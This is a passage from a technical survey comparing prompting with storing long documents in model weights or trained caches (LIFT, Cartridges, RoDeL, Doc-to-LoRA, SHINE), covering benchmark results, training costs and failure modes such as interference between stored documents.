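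How the text was divided into training examples also mattered. When a document states a fact and then rewords it, the first sentence already makes the second likely, so the second adds little to the loss and the model learns little from it. Making each sentence its own training example removes that effect. Splitting helped when the data contained the added inferences, but without them it sometimes made results worse.

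The method raised accuracy on the celebrity facts from near zero to about the level of the full prompt. It also beat the prompt on the syllogisms and, in many cases, on the encyclopedia-style data. It improved answers to reworded questions about facts that were already in the training text. The test with only a category's parent remained hard. The method adds no new information, because the reversals and conclusions were implicit in the original sentences. The extra computation turns them into sentences that the next-token loss can train on directly.

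One weakness of this result is that the local prompt showed the model how to reverse statements, which is what the test then asked for. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026), a follow-up by a group that included two of the original researchers, examined this using the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and two separate sets of invented facts. They generated inferences for one set only and trained the model on both. On questions the model could answer only by reversing a sentence, they think the benefit on the first set came mostly from training sentences that matched the test questions. On the second set, the added inferences gave no measurable improvement over plain fine-tuning, so practice at drawing conclusions from one text didn't teach the model to draw them from another.

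This limit matters less than it sounds for test-time training on documents, because the method can generate inferences from each new document as it arrives. Generating them takes more computation, since the model has to read the document in its prompt, probably many times, before training begins. Someone also has to decide which kinds of inference to generate. The later revision of LIFT, which generates questions and answers, works in much the same way, and so does Cartridges, which trains a compact memory on conversations about a text.

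Chaudhry and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, to teach it to reason in writing about facts in its own weights before answering. Unlike the added inferences, this carried over to the second set of facts. On conclusions that combine two facts, the model did almost as well as with the whole data set in its prompt. It writes down one fact from memory, then the other, so both end up in its context, where it can combine them freely.

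Models still had difficulty with reversals, where they must name a person from a description after learning the description from the name. Given a description of a free-diver, the trained model lists people it remembers, recalls what each was known for, and stops when one fits. This lets it recall facts in the direction it learned them, but it has to think of the right person before it can check them, and the checks are unreliable. Plain fine-tuning gained nothing even from sixteen attempts at each question. The reasoning model did better, but a single attempt seldom succeeded, and its score stayed well below the score with the data in the prompt.

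### Training on worked examples

Training has also done better than prompting, mostly in experiments of a different type. *Few shot Fine tuning vs. In context Learning* (2023) compared the two on Meta's OPT models, using sixteen examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning did better at most model sizes, and a fine-tuned model with 6.7 billion weights roughly matched a prompted one with 30 billion.

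A year later, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) did the most to draw attention to test-time training. It tested the method on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle gives two to seven pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the model must produce the output for a new grid. The method makes its training data from the given pairs. It removes one pair, puts the rest in the prompt, and trains the model to produce the missing output. It repeats this for every pair, in different orders and with the grids flipped, rotated or recoloured, to make up to 250 examples per puzzle. It trains a new LoRA adapter on these examples for a few steps. The model then answers the puzzle with the original pairs still in its prompt, and the method discards the adapter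 before the next puzzle.

A Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, which Akyürek and colleagues had already fine-tuned on artificial puzzles, solved 18.3% of the 400 public validation puzzles from the prompt alone and 47.1% with test-time training. Part of the higher score comes from a voting step that compared the model's answers on several transformed copies of each puzzle. The result is outdated as a measure of what AI can do. OpenAI's o3 scored 82.8% on the same puzzles in their comparison, and the average person scores about 60%. The difference between the small model's scores with and without test-time training still matters.

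Akyürek and colleagues found a smaller gain on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning and language tasks, without earlier fine-tuning or voting. With ten examples of each task in the prompt, Llama 3.1 scored 50.5%, and test-time training raised this to 57.8%. Scores rose by at least two points on twelve of the tasks, with matching brackets among the most improved. Scores fell by at least two points on two tasks, including evaluating true-or-false expressions, which dropped from 85.7% to 80.4%. The researchers suggest that training helps with strict patterns and does little for step-by-step calculation, but they leave the question open.

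The most useful experiment for the comparison with reading tested a simpler version of the method, which trained on each input and output without the other examples in view. This version is the closest to fine-tuning on a list of facts. It scored 51.5% on BIG-Bench Hard, one point above prompting alone, and solved 38% fewer puzzles than the full method on a sample of ARC. Most of the full method's gain on BIG-Bench Hard therefore came from training the model to use examples in its prompt, and those examples were still in the prompt when it answered. This is evidence for adding training to a prompt, but only weak evidence for replacing the prompt with training.

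### Rules and facts

Still, there are good reasons to think rules and facts differ. A rule benefits from repetition, as a recurring name does in LIFT, because every worked example follows it. The model is also tested on a rule in the form it practised, with the input first and the output second, whereas the reversal curse occurs when the question comes in another form.

For one experiment on rules, Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure that resembles differentiation in calculus but follows different rules, so that bˣ becomes xᵇ and "sin" becomes "meep". The model saw worked examples with some combinations of expressions and then had to transform other combinations. The fine-tuned model did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, whereas its performance had collapsed on reversed facts. With only a few examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning.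 Results from prompting stayed about the same as the number of examples grew, while fine-tuning improved steadily. Lampinen and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

The inference remedy worked less well for rules. Adding a line that named the types of expression before each answer helped fine-tuning on eight examples, but helped less on four. The benefit disappeared when the line came after the answer, or when a language model rather than a program wrote the lines. When the line comes first, the model can work out the type of problem as it answers, so the gain may come from reasoning at that point rather than from better storage in the weights.

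Long documents contain both kinds of material. A codebase follows its naming conventions in every file, but a server's port number may appear only once, and a user may well give the port and ask which server uses it.

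## Cartridges: training a compact memory from questions about the text

The Cartridges method replaces a long document's KV cache with a much smaller, trained one. Like the later revision of LIFT, it trains on questions and answers that a model writes about the document. Eyuboglu and colleagues released it in June 2025, and several groups have since tested or extended it.

### A trained cache in front of a frozen model

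A cartridge is a set of key and value vectors for p artificial positions. The developer chooses p, typically between 128 and 8,192. Gradient descent sets these vectors directly, whereas the model computes an ordinary cache from the document's text. The software loads the cartridge in place of the document's cache and adds the user's question after it. The model then attends to the artificial positions with the usual formula.

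A cartridge is a trained memory attached to a model whose own weights stay frozen, so removing the cartridge leaves the original model. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, a cartridge of 4,096 positions takes 512 MiB, compared with 16 GiB for the cache of a full context window. Unmodified software that already serves stored prompts can load a cartridge, whereas serving LoRA adapters for many users at once requires special software.

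Training key and value vectors goes back to prefix tuning, a 2021 technique for adapting a model to a task. Early versions were unstable when training started from random numbers. Eyuboglu and colleagues start instead from the cache of the document's first p tokens. On LongHealth, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about long patient records, accuracy after training was 55.3% with this method, 51.3% when starting from the cache of an unrelated Wikipedia page, and 29.9% when starting from random vectors. They also keep the first position fixed. It corresponds to the marker that begins every input, and models put a large share of attention there whatever the text.

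Eyuboglu and colleagues compared the cartridge with a LoRA adapter trained on the same data. The best cartridge reached 55.6% on LongHealth and the best adapter 47.25%. The adapter also did more damage to the model's general knowledge. On MMLU, a test unrelated to the records, the model scored 45.3% with a 1.06 GB adapter and 54.3% with a cartridge of the same size. An adapter that large has rank 1,632, about 200 times the rank-8 example given earlier, so the MMLU result is weak evidence about small adapters. The researchers had no explanation for the difference between the two methods.

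### Memorizing a document without being able to discuss it

They first trained the cartridge on the raw text with the next-token loss, much as LIFT trains an adapter. The text was the chip company AMD's annual report for 2022, which is almost 100,000 tokens long. The result looked excellent at first, because with a cache 107 times smaller than the full one, the loss on the text fell almost to zero and the model could continue any passage from the report.

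Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then wrote questions about the report. Some required a single fact, others a calculation, facts from two distant sections, or a poem about the company's finances. The model with the cartridge did poorly on everything except recitation, while the same model with the report in its prompt handled every type.

This is the failure seen in LIFT and the reversal curse, but in a trained cache instead of weights. The cartridge held the entire text in a usable amount of memory, so lack of capacity can't explain the failure.

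### Self-study

The remedy is to train on conversations about the document, which Eyuboglu and colleagues call self-study. The model generates the training data itself, without anyone labelling anything:

1. The software picks a random chunk of the document, usually 512 to 4,096 tokens long, and adds a short description, such as a note that it comes from a patient's medical record.
2. It picks one of five kinds of seed prompt, which ask for a question, a summary, a conversion of the data into a format such as JSON, a practical use of the information, or something creative.
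3. The model reads the chunk and the seed prompt and writes a message that a user might send.
4. The same model, with the chunk but without the seed prompt, answers that message. The software stores the answer along with the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest tokens at each step.
5. After repeating this tens of thousands of times, the software trains the cartridge on the conversations, with the chunks removed.

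The chunks make it possible to train on a document longer than the model's context window. But no answer draws on more than one chunk, so no training conversation links a statement on page 5 with its correction on page 200. The model has to make that link when a user asks, by attending to both in the cartridge.

The seed prompts are the same for every document and contain nothing specific to the test. Using all five kinds rather than one general request raised LongHealth accuracy from 45.8% to 51.3%. It made no difference on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, perhaps because most of its questions ask for plain facts.

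### Context distillation

Training could use the next-token loss on the generated answers. Eyuboglu and colleagues use context distillation instead, which trains the model with the cartridge to reproduce the full set of output probabilities that the model gave when it could see the chunk. With c for the chunk, x for a conversation and Z for the cartridge, training looks for the Z that minimizes

Σ₍ₓ,c₎ Σᵢ KL( P(· | c, x₁…xᵢ₋₁) ‖ P_Z(· | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) )

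The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities q is from another set p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₜ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )

The sum runs over all tokens t that could come next. Suppose the chunk gives a patient's discharge date as 14 March. When the answer reaches the date, the model that sees the chunk gives "14" a probability of 0.9, while the model with an untrained cartridge gives it 0.05. With all other tokens grouped as one, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.95), or about 2.4. A gradient step changes the key and value vectors to reduce this divergence, which reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities agree.

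The KL loss used in context distillation has the greatest advantage over the next-token loss when several words would be acceptable. If the model that sees the chunk gives equal probability to starting with "The" and "According", the next-token loss still trains towards whichever word the model happened to pick. The KL loss trains towards the equal probabilities, so less of the training goes into reproducing arbitrary word choices. On the same conversations, context distillation scored 51.3% on LongHealth and the next-token loss scored 47.6%. The gap might close with enough extra training, since scores were still rising with more steps.

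### Results against the full prompt

Eyuboglu and colleagues found that cartridges matched the quality of the full prompt with 38.6 times less memory on average across their benchmarks. The reduction ranged from about 10 times on LongHealth to about 100 times on QASPER. Methods that shrink the ordinary cache by dropping or merging entries lost quality when they halved its size. The cartridges' smaller size also raised peak throughput by a factor of 26.4.

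Eyuboglu and colleagues also tested translation of Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web, using a benchmark that provides a grammar book and a word list. The book is 484,000 tokens long, nearly four times the window of Llama 3.1 8B. With a 0.54 GB cartridge trained on the whole book, the model scored 36.1 on chrF, which measures on a scale of 100 how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference. With only the first 130,000 tokens in the prompt, it scored 11 points lower. Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion weights and a window large enough for the whole book, scored 36.3.

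The benchmark's makers also cut the book to 60,000 tokens by removing everything irrelevant to translation. The small model did about as well with this version in its prompt as with the cartridge. Self-study therefore worked about as well as having an expert select the relevant text, which is useful when no expert is available.

An independent test on LongHealth gave more modest results. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, ran the published recipe on Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered 41.5% of the questions correctly without any record, 48.7% with an untrained cartridge (the cache of the record's opening) and 59.2% after training. None of the sizes Shepard tried reached both the accuracy target and a tenfold saving in memory. The cartridge also lost some knowledge of the opening pages during training. Compared with the untrained cartridge,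 the trained one corrected 195 of 1,000 answers but got 90 wrong that had been right.

### How many questions pay for the training

Eyuboglu and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips to train one cartridge for Llama 3.1 8B, with software they had not optimized. That is 4 chip-hours, or 14,400 chip-seconds. The number of questions needed to recover it is

N = training cost / (cost per question with the full prompt − cost per question with the cartridge)

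With a document of about 120,000 tokens in context, a busy H100 generates about 130 tokens per second across its users, so a 300-token answer takes 2.3 chip-seconds. With the cartridge, the rate is 26.4 times as high, and the same answer takes 0.09 chip-seconds.

Unless the provider caches the prompt, the model also has to read the document again for every question. That takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, which is six seconds at an H100's peak speed and perhaps ten in practice.

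| | Full prompt, per question | Cartridge, per question | Saving | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document read again each time | 12.3 s | 0.09 s | 12.2 s | about 1,200 |
| Prompt already cached | 2.3 s | 0.09 s | 2.2 s | about 6,500 |

Questions about a product manual or a company's main codebase could easily reach either number, but one person's questions about a contract will not. Longer answers lower the break-even point, to about 1,900 questions in the cached case if each answer is 1,000 tokens. Training at night on idle machines makes the cartridge cheaper still. But the saving depends on having enough simultaneous users to fill the chip. The throughput figures also assume that the caches are already in the chip's memory, so they leave out the time to load a 15 GB cache for each new document.

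The half hour may not include the time to write the conversations either. A later replication used about 130,000 question-answer pairs for each document of this length. At 300 tokens a pair, that is 39 million tokens, which would take at least another hour to generate on one H100 and raise both break-even numbers by about a quarter.

Caching matters even more at the prices of hosted models. At Anthropic's rates for Claude Fable 5.2, a document of 100,000 tokens costs 80 cents per question as new input and 2 cents when cached. If Anthropic accepted cartridges, one a tenth as long would cost 0.2 cents at the cached rate, saving 79.8 cents per question over new input but only 1.8 cents over the cached document. With caching, it would therefore take about 44 times as many questions to recover the cost of training the cartridge. Providers delete cached prompts after a while, though, so a document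 that people consult twice a week is closer to the uncached case.

### Collections, and documents that change

A company with hundreds of documents would want to train one cartridge for each and load several together. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this with pairs of annual reports. When they placed two separately trained cartridges one after the other, the model answered questions about both companies better than it did with one cartridge or a truncated prompt.

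Accuracy drops sharply when many cartridges are loaded together. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained a separate cartridge for each of 20 patient records, using Qwen3-8B. The model answered 73.6% of the questions correctly with only the right patient's cartridge loaded, but 26.0% with all 20 loaded, which was worse than the 37.5% it scored with no record. Each cartridge was trained alone, so its vectors were never trained to avoid interfering with questions about other patients.

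Hardalov and colleagues therefore loaded other patients' cartridges as distractors in a quarter of the training examples. Accuracy with all 20 loaded rose to 77.8%, close to the 79.0% with the right cartridge alone. Training with at most ten cartridges loaded gave only 56.4%. For collections of hundreds of documents, the software keeps some cartridges on the chip and regularly swaps them with others on disk.

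Shepard's results suggest a simpler cause for part of the loss, which is that every cartridge begins with its own copy of the fixed start marker, while normal input has only one. Loading eight cartridges lowered accuracy by 26.25 points, and deleting the seven extra markers recovered 13.75 of those points. Shepard also tried mixing other documents into the training conversations, which did not help. The successful remedy instead showed the model the other cartridges themselves during training.

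How far a document can shrink depends on what is in it. Hardalov and colleagues measured this with only the right document's cartridge loaded. The scores below are percentages, though each benchmark has its own way of grading:

| Documents | No text | Cartridge, 100× smaller | 10× smaller | 2× smaller | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records (LongHealth) | 37.5 | 77.3 | 80.1 | 81.1 | 87.4 |
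| Stories and articles (QuALITY) | 43.6 | 76.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 82.5 |
| Technical support notes (TechQA) | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 74.7 |
| Financial reports with tables (FinQA) | 2.9 | 23.0 | 50.7 | 62.7 | 66.8 |

Performance drops most on tables of figures, as expected, since exact recall is difficult. A financial report in this set averages about 1,000 tokens, so a cartridge 100 times smaller has ten positions for a page of numbers. The original method of writing questions also made this worse by favouring the commentary over the tables. Hardalov and colleagues had a larger model write 20 varied questions at a time and sampled long documents more often. They needed only 100 to 200 questions per document, so the break-even example could probably use much less training.

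A single cartridge trained on the whole collection of patient records reached 72.6% with about 28,700 positions. Separate cartridges scored 80.1% with about 1,200 positions each. The comparison favours the separate cartridges, because the test supplied the right one for each question, while the shared cartridge had to cover all 20 patients. In practice, a search program would have to choose which cartridges to load.

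The break-even calculation assumes that the document doesn't change. Shepard found that updating a cartridge by training it only on the new material took one-fifteenth of the compute needed when all the old training data was mixed in, but after thirteen such updates the cartridge was no better than one that had never been updated. Mixing in half of the old data worked about as well as training a new cartridge and took about half the compute, although the test could only detect differences of ten points or more.

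Putting a correction in the prompt doesn't reliably help. When the prompt combined a correction with an ordinary saved cache of the outdated text, the model used the correction for about a third of the questions that combined two facts. With 512 revisions in the prompt, it used the right one less than a tenth of the time. Corrections that named the question they answered worked more than nine times in ten, including with trained cartridges. But the model accepted false corrections almost as readily when they named the question, so anyone who can write updates can control the answers.

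### Harm to unrelated questions

A user who has loaded a patient record may well ask about something else. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested unrelated questions only briefly, with MMLU. Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in detail in *Cartridges++*. They loaded a cartridge for one long document and gave the model unrelated general-knowledge questions and writing tasks.

The cartridge made the model worse at both, and did more damage than putting the full, uncompressed document in the prompt. When asked for the Dalai Lama's year of birth with patient records loaded, the model made up a sentence from the medical record and answered 1955 instead of 1935. Asked for a short biography of "John Doe", it described a man with pancreatic cancer. That biography passed an automatic test for following instructions because it began with the name, contained no commas and had the required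 highlights. An evaluation that only checks the final answer or the format will miss such errors.

The cartridge also made the model much less likely to say that it lacked information. Laguna and colleagues asked about documents of the same kind as the one in the cartridge, such as other patients' records. The model said that the information was missing 36% to 98% of the time when it had the full text, a cache reduced by dropping entries, or no text at all, but at most 10% of the time when it had a cartridge. For medical records this seems worse than a wrong answer about the Dalai Lama, because a confident reply about the wrong patient is much harder to notice.

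This happens because the self-study loss penalizes the cartridge only for wrong answers about the document, so nothing discourages its keys from drawing attention on every question. The keys of an ordinary cache come from text, and the model's original training taught it to give little attention to irrelevant text. Neither longer training nor an instruction to ignore the document when it was irrelevant fixed the problem.

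Laguna and colleagues found two remedies that worked. One mixes ordinary instructions and answers into the training data. The target probabilities for these examples come from the model without any document, so the cartridge learns not to change how the model responds to them. Using just 1% of such data helped considerably, and 5% had little or no effect on performance on questions about the document. Very large shares reduced how much the cartridge stored.

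The other remedy is a router that decides for each question whether to load the cartridge. It turns the question into a vector, compares it with the ten most similar self-study questions, and loads the cartridge if the average similarity is high enough. It accepted more than 90% of relevant questions and rejected more than 90% of unrelated ones. Rejected questions go to the model without the cartridge. But because the router relies on similarity, a question about another patient would probably get through, and the model would still have to respond that the answer isn't available.

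### Training the writer and the reader

Self-study uses the same model to write answers with the text in view and to answer new questions from what training has stored, without first training it for either task. *RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trains the model for each task separately. It stores each document in a rank-16 LoRA adapter instead of a cache, so it changes the weights the model computes with. Two more adapters, shared by all documents, adjust how the model writes and how it reads.

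Reinforcement learning trains both the writer and the reader. The writer produces four sets of answers to questions about a document, and the software trains a separate document adapter on each set. The reader then uses each adapter to answer a test question without seeing the text. It is rewarded for the words its answers share with the correct answer, and the writer gets a higher reward for the sets that led to better answers. The writer therefore learns to produce answers that the reader can use, even if a human would have explained the text differently.

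Yan and colleagues trained the two roles on only 270 short documents, with Qwen3.5-4B as the model. The table gives the average word-overlap scores at the end of training, on two benchmarks like the training data and on eight others:

| | Two familiar benchmarks | Eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone, no document | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| Document adapter, neither role trained | 23.4 | 30.1 |
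| Only the writer trained | 24.2 | 39.7 |
| Only the reader trained | 34.6 | 41.8 |
| Both trained, in turn | 36.9 | 44.9 |
| Both trained at the same time | 44.2 | 47.2 |
| Whole document in the prompt | 46.7 | 42.5 |

Training the reader alone helped more than training the writer alone, even though the adapters it read came from the untrained model. Those adapters therefore already held much of the document's information, but the untrained model couldn't retrieve it. This supports the work on the reversal curse that attributes the difficulty to retrieving facts.

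The last row probably makes the method look better than it is. The reader was trained to give short answers that match a reference, but the model with the document in its prompt was not. On TriviaQA, that model scored 47.6 with the relevant Wikipedia page and 48.2 without it, so something other than missing information limited its score. A fair comparison would give it the same training with the document in its prompt.

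Preparing the two shared adapters took about 36 hours on eight chips, but this only has to be done once. Writing a research paper of about 5,000 tokens into its own adapter then took 35 seconds on average. This saved 2.1 seconds per answer when the two roles trained in turn, so it breaks even after 17 questions. Conversations of about 24,000 tokens took 634 seconds and saved 6.4 seconds per answer, so they break even after 99 questions. Both break-even counts would be higher against a stored prompt cache, because the comparison rereads the whole document for every question. Most of the writing time goes into gradient steps on the document adapter, which Doc-to-LoRA replaces with a single pass through another network.

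## Doc-to-LoRA: producing the weight change in one pass

LIFT, Cartridges and RoDeL all run a training loop for every new document. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, can instead turn a document into a LoRA adapter in a single forward pass. The developer trains the hypernetwork once, in advance, on a very large number of other documents, and it must then generalize to documents that weren't in its training data.

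Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adapter*, built an early version for two chat models with 7 billion weights each. The frozen model reads the text and produces a vector h for every token at each layer. The generator adds up the outer products of these vectors (tables of every entry multiplied by every other) and turns the sum into a weight change:

ΔW = A₁ · norm( A₂ (Σₘ hₘ hₘᵀ) B₁ ) · B₂

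Training sets the four outer matrices once for all documents. The sum is the same size for 500 tokens as for 30,000, and the generator can add new text to it without rereading the old, but all the tokens have to share that fixed space. With contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, the adapted model reached an F1 score of 31.5 on questions about news articles, compared with 19.5 after fine-tuning. F1 measures word overlap with a reference answer and penalizes both missing and extra words.

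### From activations to an adapter

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI, February 2026) instead lets the adapter grow with the document. Its main test model is Google's 2-billion-weight Gemma 2, which has an 8,000-token window.

The frozen Gemma first reads the document, and the software keeps the vector with which each token enters each of the 26 layers. For a document of N tokens, that gives N vectors per layer. The hypernetwork has to turn them into two matrices, A and B, whose sizes don't depend on N. It uses cross-attention, which is ordinary attention except that the queries come from outside the text. Here they are eight vectors that stay the same for every document. Each collects a weighted average over all N tokens:

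uᵢ = Σⱼ share(i, j) vⱼ,  for i = 1 to 8

The real network repeats this step eight times, refining the vectors each time. However long the text, the result is eight latent vectors of 512 numbers for each layer. An output head, one per layer, then turns each uᵢ into a row aᵢ of A and a column bᵢ of B. The changed layer computes

W′z = Wz + α Σᵢ bᵢ (aᵢ · z)

Each pair adds more of bᵢ to the layer's output the more the layer's input z points in the direction aᵢ. Doc-to-LoRA changes only the last matrix of each MLP. With eight pairs per layer, the pairs in all 26 layers contain 2.4 million numbers, or 4.6 MiB. The hypernetwork that generates them has 309 million weights.

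For long documents, the software cuts the text into chunks of up to 8,000 tokens and generates a separate rank-8 adapter for each. It joins them along the rank dimension, which means stacking the A matrices on top of one another and placing the B matrices side by side. Multiplied out, this is a sum:

BA = B⁽¹⁾A⁽¹⁾ + B⁽²⁾A⁽²⁾ + … + B⁽ᴷ⁾A⁽ᴷ⁾

A document of 32,000 tokens therefore gets an adapter of rank 32. The model never has to hold the whole text in its context window, so the window doesn't limit the document's length. However, the hypernetwork processes each chunk separately. If chunk 1 names the defendant and chunk 3 says only "the defendant", the model can connect the two only when it answers a question with both adapters in place.

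### Training on millions of documents

Training looks for the hypernetwork weights φ that minimize

Σ₍c₎ Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ KL( P_W(y | c, x) ‖ P_W+H(c)(y | x) )

Here c is a document, x is a question about it, y is the frozen model's answer with the document in its prompt, and H(c) is the adapter that the hypernetwork, with weights φ, generates from c. This is the context distillation loss from Cartridges, but it trains one φ for all documents instead of a separate cartridge for each. The gradient passes through the frozen model and the adapter, but training updates only φ.

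Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on about 3.2 million texts, nearly all of them educational web pages, and none longer than 2,344 tokens. A larger Gemma model wrote ten questions about each web page, and the small model answered them with the page in its context. For the first 80,000 steps, the hypernetwork produced one adapter per text. For the last 20,000, it often worked from several chunks, so that it learned to produce adapters that can be added together.

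Training the hypernetwork took about five days on eight H200 chips, a version of the H100 with more memory. That is about 960 chip-hours, enough to distill about 7,400 long documents one by one at the 465 seconds each that the same researchers measured. This total probably doesn't include the time to write tens of millions of questions. A company with a few hundred manuals would be better off distilling each one separately, unless somebody else has already trained a hypernetwork for its target model, since each model needs its own.

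### A needle the network expects

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" is hidden in a long text, and the model has to give the number without the text in its prompt. The hypernetwork trained on inputs of 32 to 256 tokens, but the adapted model matched Gemma with the full text in its prompt up to Gemma's 8,000-token window. Its accuracy stayed close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, then slowly declined. Gemma with the text in its prompt failed abruptly once the text exceeded its window. On a 128,000-token text, it also needed more than 12 GB of additional memory to answer, while the adapted model needed less than 50 MB.

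The needle was easy to find, though, because its wording never changed and the training question was identical to the test question. The hypernetwork could therefore learn to look for "special magic number" and ignore everything else, so a chunk without those words would add almost nothing to the sum. There are only 10,000 four-digit numbers, so the adapter has to store about 13 bits of information in its millions of parameters. Charakorn and colleagues also simplified the method for this experiment by training directly on the correct number instead of distilling. The whole run took three hours on one chip.

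In practice, an adapter has to be ready before anyone knows the question, so it has to store many details, such as an account number, a delivery date and a witness's name, without mixing them up. A haystack test with only one number can't measure that. A harder version would hide dozens of numbers, each for a different thing, and choose the question after generating the adapter. The result does show that adapters for many chunks can be added together without losing a signal from one of them, at least if the other chunks contain nothing like it.

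### Scores on real questions

For question answering, Charakorn and colleagues used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that accounts for word order, and divided it by the score of the same model with the text in its prompt. Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% of the full-prompt score on SQuAD, a set of questions about single Wikipedia paragraphs. It reached about 91% on ROPES, which applies a passage to a new situation, and about 66% on DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic. Part of the shortfall comes from the adapter's small size, since increasing its rank from 8 to 16 raised the relative score from 81.4% to 89.6% on SQuAD and from 65.5% to 71.1% on DROP.

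The long-document tests used texts of up to 32,000 tokens from LongBench. They compared the hypernetwork with distilling each document separately, using 25 generated questions. As an upper bound, the researchers also distilled on the test question itself, which nobody could do in practice:

| | 2WikiMultihopQA | MultiFieldQA | QASPER | Time per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.857 | 0.481 | 0.534 | 0.2 s |
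| Distillation, 25 generated questions | 0.745 | 0.528 | 0.480 | 410–465 s |
| Distillation on the test question | 0.901 | 1.041 | 0.945 | about 40 s |
| Truncated prompt, actual ROUGE-L score | 0.339 | 0.394 | 0.384 | – |

The first column is the one usually quoted. On the other two benchmarks, Doc-to-LoRA kept only about half of the full-prompt score, and distillation did slightly better than Doc-to-LoRA on MultiFieldQA. The full-prompt baseline is also weak, since that model read a truncated document and scored below 0.4 on all three benchmarks. A score of 1 means matching that model, so 0.857 on 2WikiMultihopQA is an actual score of about 0.29. The questions in that benchmark concern facts from Wikipedia, some of which a model knows without reading the document. When Charakorn and colleagues repeated the long-document tests with the 7-billion-weight Mistral model, none of the methods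 that store text in weights did noticeably better than giving the model no document, and the researchers had no explanation.

Distillation also had a small budget of up to 100 questions, while Cartridges trains on tens of thousands of conversations. On a sample of SQuAD passages, distillation's score rose from 0.506 with 20 questions to 0.650 with 100, which took more than ten minutes per passage. Doc-to-LoRA scored 0.866 in under a tenth of a second. Charakorn and colleagues expect that distillation would score higher than Doc-to-LoRA with hundreds or thousands of questions. The hypernetwork's main advantage is speed, and ten minutes is far too long to wait in a chat that has just received a new file.

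The Doc-to-LoRA paper's comparison with Generative Adapter shows that a higher ROUGE-L score can go with less complete answers. On SQuAD with Mistral, Generative Adapter scored 0.632, above both Doc-to-LoRA (0.515) and the full prompt (0.519). But its answers contained 64% of the reference words, compared with 84% for Doc-to-LoRA and 92% for the full prompt. Generative Adapter had trained on short reference answers and so gave short ones, which ROUGE-L rewards.

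### Mixed-up facts and unrelated questions

*Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, November 2026) examined the released hypernetworks as a way to store what an assistant remembers about its users. With a single SQuAD passage stored in the adapter, Gemma reached an F1 score of 0.755, compared with 0.882 when the passage was in its prompt. Among the questions that the model could answer with the text but not with the adapter, 46% of the wrong answers were correct answers to other questions about the same passage. The share was 10% for the model without any document. The adapter had stored the passage's names and dates but had not reliably linked them to the right questions, a failure that a haystack test with only one number cannot reveal.

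Adding adapters for several documents did far more damage. With one relevant document and seven irrelevant ones, the F1 score fell from 0.740 to 0.198, while the model with all eight texts in its prompt scored 0.870. Much of this follows from the formulas for attention and joined adapters. Attention shares sum to one and depend on the question, so an irrelevant document gets a small share. Each joined adapter instead adds its correction to every token, and only the match between aᵢ and z limits the correction's size. *Latent Merger* (2026) also found that generated adapters for different documents resemble one another much more than fine-tuned ones do, so their corrections are more likely to add up in the same direction than to cancel. Scaling the adapters down as their number grows raised the score only to 0.301.

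The simplest remedy is to put all the text through the hypernetwork together. In a test of personal preferences, an assistant scored 39.1% when it received its consolidated notes about the user as one adapter and 39.0% when it received them as text. With a separate adapter for each note, it scored 27.4%, or 38.7% after scaling. The single adapter saved only about 1,400 of some 10,000 tokens, because the assistant also retrieved past conversations as text.

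The adapter can also lower the model's score on questions unrelated to the document. Charakorn and colleagues replaced each SQuAD passage with the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and kept the questions the same. The adapter lowered the score from 0.201 to 0.096, although the sentence contains no information that could interfere with the answers. When they used a chapter from an unrelated book instead, the score fell from 0.175 to 0.126. Separate distillation did not cause such drops. They suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document, because every training question was, and suggest adding irrelevant questions to the training data. Laguna and colleagues later found that this works for cartridges.

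### Letting the layers exchange information

In Doc-to-LoRA, the adapter for layer 3 depends only on the vectors entering layer 3. In real training, the change to an early layer depends on everything after it, because the gradient is computed backward from the output. Two other methods try to restore some of this dependence on later layers.

*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appends 148 learned placeholder tokens to the document and runs the whole sequence through Qwen3-8B, fitted with a small adapter for this purpose. The placeholders gather information from the text at every layer. A small transformer then passes information between placeholders and between layers, including from late layers back to early ones, and its output splits directly into the A and B matrices of the generated adapter. *SHINE* uses 148 placeholders so that they hold at least as many numbers as the generated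 adapter, which avoids a bottleneck.

On conversations of 15 questions about a short text, SHINE reached an F1 score of 55.6 after 0.3 seconds of preparation. Fine-tuning an adapter of the same rank took 29 seconds and reached 33.0. The full prompt reached 69.4. But the adapter has a fixed size, and the researchers also tested what happens as the text grows by joining SQuAD passages together:

| F1 score on SQuAD | One passage | 512 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
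|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 22.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| SHINE | 63.6 | 53.4 | 44.5 | 37.5 |
| Text in the prompt | 86.8 | 85.9 | 85.1 | 84.9 |

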